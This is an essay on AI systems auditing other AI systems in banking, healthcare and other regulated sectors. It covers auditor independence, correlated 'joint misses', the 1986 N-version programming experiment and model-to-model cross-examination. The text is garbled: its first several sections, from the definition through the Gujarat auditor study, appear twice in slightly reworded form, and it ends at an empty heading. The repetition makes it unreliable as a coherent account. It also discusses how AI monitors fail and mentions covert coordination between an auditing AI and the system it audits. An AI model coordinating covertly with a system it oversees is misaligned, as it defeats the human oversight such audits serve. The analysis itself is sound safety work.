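# AI systems auditing other AI systems in regulated sectors

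## What it means for one AI system to audit another

An AI system (the *auditing system*) audits another (the *audited system*) when it checks the other's output or conduct against a standard and reports the faults it finds. A bank might use one model to grant or refuse loans and a second to search the refusals for discrimination. A hospital might use one model to give treatment advice and another to check it. Regulated bodies are starting to work this way because people cannot review everything AI systems produce. Alan Shark, a scholar of public administration, argues in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* that nearly every AI policy requires human oversight, while the systems run at a speed and volume that no human staff can follow. An auditing system does not tire and can check millions of outputs, but how many faults it finds depends largely on how much its mistakes differ from those of the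 system it checks.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) broadly defines an audit as an independent examination that ends in an opinion. An audit of an AI system follows a structured procedure and compares the system's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. A model that only polishes another model's answers is therefore not auditing them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) would let AI systems generate hypotheses and evidence but reserve the opinion for a named human with authority to withhold it. On that view, the auditing system does the checking within an audit, and a person remains accountable for the conclusion.

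In the loan example, only one system audits the other. Auditing becomes mutual when each system checks the other, as when two models question each other's answers. This yields more checks but adds no third system, so a fault that both systems overlook still goes undetected. It also opens a channel between them, and Ghanem and Al-Bander list covert coordination between auditor and audited among the faults an audit must guard against.

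### Where the idea came from

Mökander dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and traces a second line of its history through workplace safety inspection. In both cases, the auditors were people. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) made an early and explicit proposal to give the work to software, as did a shorter article by the same authors that year, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. Amitai Etzioni was a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni was a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

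The Etzionis proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which they called "AI Guardians". Their main example is a bank sued for refusing loans to a disproportionate number of Black applicants. The bank replies that it told its software supplier to exclude race and any stand-in for race, such as postal code. The plaintiffs point to Black applicants who were refused despite having credit scores as good as those of white applicants who got loans. The court needs to know whether someone at the bank deliberately made the program consider race, or whether the program learned from the data to use race as a proxy for something else. The Etzionis argue that an expert witness cannot tell, because no human can find the answer by reading the program and the program keeps no record of its steps. They therefore call for an "Interrogator", an AI program that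 examines the lending program.

The Etzionis were right about scale and opacity but said less about how a Guardian might itself fail. They held that Guardians have no motives or interests of their own, and that a Guardian can be simpler than the system it oversees, as a circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring of a house. *Keeping AI Legal* acknowledges having no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and relies on an off-switch controlled by humans. Neither article considers that a Guardian might have the same blind spot as the program it monitors. This possibility was easier to overlook in 2016, before so many products depended on a handful of large models. Shark's commentary lists it as a risk, because two models that learned from similar data may repeat each other's biases instead of exposing them.

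### When a check happens, and what a regulator can do with it

A check before release usually means trying to break the audited system. One model generates difficult cases, and a developer sees which ones the other handles badly. The main advantage is that mistakes at this stage harm nobody, but the result holds only for the version tested. The Etzionis thought it useless to certify a self-driving car only once, before release, because the car keeps learning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that accurate conclusions about the most capable general-purpose models can also become misleading within days or weeks, so audit findings should lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding.

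During operation, the auditing system reviews decisions as the audited system makes them. The Etzionis imagined a program that continually checks whether a car is obeying the speed limit as it drives. In a bank or hospital, the equivalent would check for drift, a decline in performance as data or circumstances change. Such a monitor has to be fast, and each false alarm interrupts work.

Other checks take place after a complaint, crash or lawsuit, when someone has to reconstruct what happened. Examples include the loan case and the Etzionis' hypothetical company, whose newly bought drones keep crashing and which cannot tell whether the cause is sabotage or a design flaw. These checks are limited by the records that survive. Brundage and colleagues want to combine all these kinds of check: periodic deep reviews of whatever changes slowly, extra reviews after serious incidents or major new releases,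 and automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. They also think that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. This is a problem for a hospital or small bank, which has little say over its supplier.

A *sector regulator*, the public body that supervises one industry (such as banking or medical devices), can use an AI check in three ways.

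A regulator can require firms to use one AI system to audit another. The Etzionis proposed something similar for surveillance software, with laws requiring its operators to submit to AI Guardians. The regulator must then decide what counts as an adequate audit, because otherwise firms will buy the cheapest one.

A regulator can run the auditing system itself. *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that bank regulators, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, have trouble hiring and are building their own AI agents. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communications. These tools mostly monitor firms and markets, but they are auditing another AI when an AI system took the position or wrote the message under review.

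A regulator can instead accept a firm's own check as evidence. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group of US state regulators has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The group's members supervise about 79% of the country's banks. A bank that uses one AI system to check another could well include the results among those documents, and the examiner would then have to judge how much they prove.

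### Two kinds of independence

Whether one AI system's review of another counts as an audit depends on the reviewer's independence. That involves two largely unrelated questions: who chooses, controls and pays the auditor, and whether the two systems make errors on the same cases.

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid matters, though it comes from a study of human auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Industrial plants in Gujarat hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. For a random half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditor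 at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new one cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the effect does not come from having picked better auditors. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because they were all introduced together.

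The people who select an auditing system, set its thresholds and decide which results to pass on have repeat business to win, even though the system itself does not. The Etzionis' remark that Guardians have no interests of their own therefore seems to me too reassuring.

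## What it means for one AI system to audit another

An AI system (the *auditing system*) audits another (the *audited system*) when it checks the other's output or conduct against a standard and reports the faults it finds. A bank might use one model to grant or refuse loans and a second to search the refusals for discrimination. A hospital might use a second model to check the treatment advice of the first. Regulated bodies are starting to work this way because people cannot review everything such systems produce. In Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark, a scholar of public administration, argues that nearly every AI policy demands human oversight, while the systems run at a speed and volume that no human staff can follow. An auditing system can go through millions of outputs without tiring, but how much it detects depends largely on how far its mistakes differ from those of the system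 it checks.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination that ends in an opinion. For AI, the examination follows a structured procedure and compares past or present behaviour with predetermined standards, regulations or norms. A model that only polishes another model's answers is therefore not auditing them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) would let AI systems generate hypotheses and evidence but reserve the opinion for a named human with authority to withhold it. On this view, a person remains accountable for the audit's conclusion even when an AI system does the checking.

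In the loan example, only one system audits the other. Auditing becomes mutual when each system checks the other, as when two models check each other's answers. This adds checks but no outside reviewer, so a fault that both systems miss goes undetected. It also opens a communication channel between them, and Ghanem and Al-Bander list covert coordination between auditor and audited among the faults an audit must guard against.

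### Where the idea came from

Mökander dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and traces a second lineage through workplace safety inspection. In both, the auditors were people. Etzioni and Etzioni made an early and explicit proposal to give the work to software in two 2016 articles, *Keeping AI Legal* and the shorter *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*.

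The Etzionis wanted to divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, called "AI Guardians". Their main example is a bank sued for refusing a disproportionate number of Black applicants. The bank replies that it ruled out any software that used race or a stand-in for race, such as postal code. The plaintiffs point to Black applicants who were refused loans despite having credit scores as good as those of white applicants who got them. The court needs to know whether someone at the bank deliberately made the program consider race, or whether the program learned from the data to use race as a proxy for something else. The Etzionis argue that an expert witness cannot tell, because no human can find the answer by reading the program and the program keeps no record of its steps. They conclude that an AI program is needed to examine the lending program.

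The Etzionis were right about scale and opacity but said less about how a Guardian might itself fail. They held that Guardians have no motives or interests of their own, and that a Guardian can be simpler than the system it oversees, as a circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring of a house. *Keeping AI Legal* admits to having no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and relies on an off-switch controlled by humans. Neither article considers that a Guardian might have the same blind spot as the program it watches. This risk was easier to overlook in 2016, before so many products relied on a few large models. Shark's commentary includes the risk that two models trained on similar data may repeat each other's biases instead of exposing them.

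### When a check happens, and what a regulator can do with it

A check before release usually means trying to make the audited system fail. One model generates difficult cases, and the developer sees which ones the audited system handles badly. The main advantage is that mistakes at this stage harm nobody, but the result holds only for the version tested. The Etzionis thought it wrong to certify a self-driving car only once, because it keeps learning after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that audit findings on the most capable general-purpose models should lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

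During operation, the auditing system reads decisions as the audited system makes them. The Etzionis imagined a monitor program that travels in the car and keeps checking the speed limit. In a bank or hospital, the equivalent would watch for drift, a decline in performance as data or circumstances change. Such a monitor has to be fast, and each false alarm interrupts real business.

Other checks reconstruct what happened after a complaint, a crash or a lawsuit. Examples include the loan case and the Etzionis' example of a company that owns several hundred drones of a make that keeps crashing, and cannot tell whether the cause is sabotage or a design flaw. These checks are limited by the records that survive. Brundage and colleagues want all these kinds of checks combined, with periodic deep reviews of whatever changes slowly, extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases, and automated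 monitoring of whatever changes fast. They also think that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. That is a problem for a hospital or a small bank, which has little influence over its supplier.

A *sector regulator*, such as a bank supervisor or a medical device agency, is a public body that supervises one industry. It can use an AI check in three ways.

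A regulator can require firms to run an AI system that audits their other AI systems. The Etzionis proposed laws requiring AI Guardians to audit surveillance software. The regulator must then decide what counts as an adequate check, or firms will be tempted to buy the cheapest.

A regulator can run the auditing system itself. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that bank regulators, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, have trouble hiring and are building their own AI agents. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communications. Such a tool counts as an auditing system here when an AI system took the position or wrote the message the tool is checking.

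Alternatively, a regulator can accept a firm's own check as evidence. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group of US state regulators has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The group's members supervise about 79% of the country's banks. A bank that uses one AI system to check another could well include the results in those documents, and the examiner would then have to judge how much they prove.

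### Two kinds of independence

That judgement depends on independence, which has two largely unrelated meanings here. One concerns who chooses, controls and pays the auditor. The other concerns whether the two systems make errors on the same cases.

There is good evidence that payment affects audits, though it comes from human auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The going price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. For a random half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central pool.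 An independent agency re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better recruits do not explain the effect. All four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the effect.

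The people who select an auditing system, set its thresholds and decide which results to pass on may well want repeat business, so their interests can bias the audit even though the software has none of its own. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine will gradually begin to rubber-stamp them. As alternatives, they list payment by insurers, from a regulator-administered pool or through an industry levy, but they do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence.

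Changing how an auditor is paid does not make its errors more independent of the audited firm's. A regulator could appoint an auditor and pay it from public funds, but if the auditor ran the same model as the firm, it would report honestly and still miss much of what the firm missed. A bank's own staff could check its lending model with one that errs on quite different loans, and then withhold the findings. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the two kinds of independence separately, and also grade how easily someone could have tampered with the evidence.

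### The arithmetic of joint misses

A system's *error profile* is the pattern of cases it gets wrong, as distinct from how often it errs. Two systems that each miss 10% of faults may miss different faults or exactly the same ones. A fault that both miss is a *joint miss*. The probability of a joint miss depends on the miss rate of the audited system (pA), the miss rate of the auditing system (pB) and their *error correlation* (ρ), which measures how much their errors overlap beyond what chance would produce at those miss rates. A ρ of 0 means no overlap beyond chance, and a ρ of 1 means the two systems miss exactly the same faults.

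To get the formula, score each system 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it notices. The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − pA·pB. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score with mean p is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this equation for *false agreement*, in which two systems both accept the same false claim.

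If both miss rates are 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. At ρ = 0, both systems miss 1% of faults, so the auditing system catches 90% of what the audited system missed. At ρ = 0.44, the joint miss is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, so the auditing system catches about half. At ρ = 1, the joint miss is 10% and the auditing system catches nothing, although its own miss rate has not changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred the value 0.44 from a panel of language models that judged short texts, so it is only an indication for audits.

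When two systems have different miss rates, the rate at which both miss the same case can't exceed the lower of the two. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of miss rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.5%. In the worst case it is 5%, ten times as high, even though each system's accuracy is unchanged.

A regulator choosing an auditing system should consider its miss rate as well as ρ, because both affect how often the two systems miss the same fault. Suppose the audited system misses 10% of faults, and an alternative auditing system has a ρ of only 0.1 but misses 40%. Both systems would miss about 5.5% of faults, slightly more than with the accurate but correlated auditing system above.

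Daily use doesn't reveal any of this, because when both systems miss a fault, neither flags it, and the log looks the same as when both correctly find no fault. Estimating ρ directly requires a set of cases with known answers, much as the Gujarat researchers needed a second set of readings.

The obvious remedy is to add more auditing systems, and correlation limits that too. The *effective number of votes* is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel. For n judges, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is:

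n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one household or village give a pollster less information than the same number of strangers. It calculates how many independent judges would give an average error with the same variance. As n grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found such upper limits "remarkably low" for estimates from dependent sources. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured about 2.2 effective votes in a panel of nine language models.

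The table applies both formulas, with every miss rate at 10%.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Joint miss, two systems | Share of the audited system's misses caught | Effective votes from nine judges | Ceiling on effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

### False flags

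An auditing system can catch every fault by flagging every decision, but it would then be useless. A system's catch rate therefore means little without its *false-flag rate*, the share of sound outputs that it wrongly reports as faulty.

Suppose an AI system audits 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If it catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound decisions, it raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its flags are right. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 99 times as many sound decisions as errors. For half the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

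A reviewer still gains by reading 585 files instead of 10,000, and will find 90 of the 100 errors if they read the last file as carefully as the first, after several hundred false alarms. The gain is smaller when the two systems' errors are correlated. If the auditing system shares so many of the audited system's blind spots that it catches only half the errors, and its false-flag rate stays at 5%, the reviewer reads 545 files to find 50 errors.

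It also does not help much to run several auditing systems and send a file to a human whenever any one of them objects. If nine systems each wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions, independently of one another, together they would flag about 37% of those decisions, or some 3,700 files. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want an audit report to give both the catch rate and the false-flag rate, or neither.

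## The 1986 test of 27 independently written programs

Safety engineers faced the problem of joint misses decades before anyone proposed that AI should audit AI. To guard against a hardware component wearing out, a designer can install three and use the majority output, because parts seldom wear out at the same moment. Software, however, fails because of mistakes in its design, and Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), pointed out that copying a program also copies its dormant faults. He advocated an alternative called *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write separate programs to one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output.

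Advocates hoped that people who worked separately would make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Some advocates thought each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Another was to run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which the versions agreed, without working out the right answers. An audit that treats agreement between two AI systems as evidence of correctness also assumes that the systems make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran two in the Gothenburg area, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

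### The experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work separately. They published their test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Earlier experiments could not settle the question. In two of them, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever the program versions agreed, which hid any mistakes the versions shared.

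Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, all graduate students or advanced undergraduates, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

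They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases, which they equated to about 20 years of operation. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of cases.

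Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the distance between them did not prevent shared faults.

The figure of 1,255 counts each case once, no matter how many programs failed on it. An audit involves a pair of systems, so the number of joint failures by pairs is more relevant. Knight and Leveson's table of multiple failures implies 4,550 of these, about 36 times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Yet when one program failed, another picked at random failed with it only about 2% of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.02 in the joint-miss formula.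 Even this small correlation matters because the programs rarely failed. The product of two failure rates is therefore tiny, and nearly all the joint failures come from the correlation term.

On these figures, a second program would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures, which is good for most purposes but not for anyone who was counting on 99.93%. The average is also somewhat inflated, because one weak program produced half of all the failures, and in at least 87% of those cases no other program failed with it.

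### Which mistakes coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults that coincided were mostly subtler than the rest, which were ordinary slips such as using the wrong array index. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Even so, this shared mistake made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

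Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if, seen from one of the points, the other two are in the same direction, at an angle of zero, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

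Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution. Comparing how two systems are built is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will fail together, and someone has to run both on the same cases to find out.

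### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly charged that the programming had been casual and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, but acknowledged that one of those experiments may have used harder test cases. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, since a tester may overlook the same special case as the programmer.

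In the critics' rival experiment, six UCLA teams wrote programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted matching faults rather than cases where programs failed together, and that nobody had published a test of whether those programs failed independently. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

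Joseph argued that two versions that give different wrong answers should not count as failing together. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to deliver an answer. That is a good reply for a flight computer, but Joseph's argument is stronger for an audit, because two different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong.

The use of students is a fair criticism, but it applies to all these experiments. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience. Replication is the better answer to the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), a similar study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, used 20 programs from four universities. Knight and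 Leveson report that it reached the same conclusion. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the paper.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Programs in all three languages must therefore have failed on nearly the same few hundred cases, so changing the language did very little to prevent joint failures.

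Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had insisted that ambiguity caused none of their common faults. The disagreement matters for audits because the auditing system and the system it audits apply the same rule or standard. If the rule is unclear, both may misread it in the same way, even if they were built very differently.

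### Several versions against one good one

Knight and Leveson's data suggest that using several versions helps, and they never claimed it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate that groups of three voting programs from the 1986 experiment failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. In the 2026 repeat, the mean number of failures was 387 for single programs and 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

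Les Hatton argued in 1997 that this makes several ordinary versions more cost-effective than one excellent version, and increasingly so as the reliability target rises. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the advantage grows with the target. In the NASA experiment, groups of three failed 64 times less often than single programs under conditions where the single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs. Under the four conditions where single programs failed on fewer than one input in 2,000, groups of three failed only two to five times less often. The 1986 data mostly show the opposite trend, with larger gains once the worst programs are removed. Neither experiment was designed to answer the question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend will hold.

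These figures are also averages over many possible groups. Some groups of three in the 1986 data were less reliable than some single programs, and no group was more reliable than the six programs that never failed. A bank that buys an auditing system gets one specific pair of systems, which may be more or less reliable than the average.

### Why programs that share nothing still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. They considered all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input x, the *difficulty function* θ(x), which they called the intensity of coincident errors, is the share of those programs that fail on x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a randomly chosen program.

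Now choose two programs independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², so at that level they really are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, and the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, programs chosen this way will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even though their programmers shared only the specification.

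Suppose that a program has a 1% chance of failing on each of 90% of cases and a 50% chance on each of the other 10%. A single program then fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% of cases. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 5.9% of 5.9%, or 0.35%. The true figure is 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)², or 2.5%, about seven times as high. When one program fails, the case is probably a hard one, which raises the other's chance of failing from 5.9% to about 43%.

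Voting does not help much in this example. On the hard cases, a majority of any odd number of programs is as likely to be wrong as a single program, so the overall failure rate cannot fall below 5%. If more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000 and no input on which more than a tenth of programs fail. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

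The difficulty function depends on how people write the programs, and this offers a way out. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

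The covariance is negative when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. If the second method in the example above had its 50% failure chance on a different tenth of cases, each program would still fail on 5.9% of cases, but both would fail on only about 0.11%, a third of what independence predicts.

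This is much harder to achieve in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. The second method's own failure rate also matters, as it does with auditing systems.

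### Common causes, and how regulators treat diversity

Hard cases are one reason separate systems fail together. Another is a *common-cause failure*, in which two supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause, such as a power supply, a component or a design flaw. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

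Reliability engineers express the risk as the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. With a beta of 0.05, a common cause disables both on one demand in 20,000. If all their failures were independent, both would fail on only one demand in a million. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, includes a checklist for estimating beta. It gives values between 0.005 and 0.05 for programmable electronics, with lower values for diverse designs. The checklist covers hardware failures and can't be used to estimate mistakes in software, although the 2% overlap between the programs of 1986 falls inside its range. Ghanem and Al-Bander have since applied the beta factor to AI auditors.

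Regulators in aviation and nuclear power value diversity but do not accept it as grounds for multiplying failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually read as no more than one in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

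According to Littlewood and colleagues, the civil aviation guidelines of 1992 did not require software diversity. A manufacturer could offer it in place of some standard assurance practices, but had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, though their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps guard against errors in the requirements, which every version would have inherited. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

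Nuclear plants commonly run diverse channels in parallel, each able to shut the reactor down by itself, according to *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky. The US general design criteria for nuclear power plants require designers of protection systems to use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical", but give no numerical credit for doing so.

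Littlewood and colleagues conclude that two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands cannot be assumed to make a one-in-a-million system, so the pair's failure rate has to be measured. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands and underwent this kind of test. The UK's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted one in 1,000 after a risk study showed that this higher rate would be tolerable.

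## Cross-examination of one model by another

In cross-examination, an auditing system (the *examiner*) questions the audited system (the *examinee*) about something it has stated and treats contradictions among its answers as a sign of error. Comparing the outputs of two programs, by contrast, exposes a fault only when the outputs differ. The examiner does not need to know the right answer, so cross-examination suits a bank or hospital that has no set of cases with verified answers.

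*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapts courtroom cross-examination to language models. The examinee model makes a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and the examiner model writes questions to test it. After the examinee answers, the examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner must then give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and any other reply counts as a rejection. In the Hera example, the examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as the goddess, so the examiner rejected the claim.

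An examination took six or seven questions on average. Many questions rephrased the claim, in case the examinee answered differently the second time. Others asked about something the claim implied, or broke the claim into parts.

### What the 2023 tests found

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, which covered trivia, simple facts and real users' queries. OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined claims by LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. The table gives the ranges across the four datasets when the majority of three examinations decided the verdict. The last column is for a simpler check, asking the examinee whether it was sure.

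| Examiner and examinee | Wrong claims caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | Wrong claims caught by "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT | 76–84% | 82–87% | 18–36% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 71–78% | 79–83% | 18–23% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B | 74–77% | 80–88% | 14–38% |

Another simple check flagged claims that the examinee had assigned a low probability. For GPT-3, it caught 70% to 86% of wrong claims, but only 39% to 61% of the claims it flagged were wrong.

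In these tests, 19% to 54% of ChatGPT's claims were wrong, so precision would be much lower in a bank where only 1% of decisions are wrong, as in the earlier example. Together, the published figures imply that ChatGPT rejected 3% to 15% of its own correct claims. Unclear verdicts probably account for some of these false flags, since 9% to 15% of examinations ended without a definite answer.

Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, because GPT-3's scores fell sharply without them. However, they seem to have compared a single examination without follow-ups to the majority result of three examinations with them. A single examination with follow-ups scored at most four points higher than one without, and usually one point or less, so most of the gain probably came from repeating the examination.

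Models of that period also wrote many useless questions. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to grade follow-up questions about a model's explanations. When Llama 3 wrote the questions unaided, 38% got top marks, while 45% were clear yes-or-no questions that could not have revealed a contradiction. The best alternative, which first broke the explanation into simple statements, raised the share with top marks to 45% but failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time.

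Newer models may well ask better questions, but some errors would survive even a perfect examiner.

### A loan file with two different mistakes

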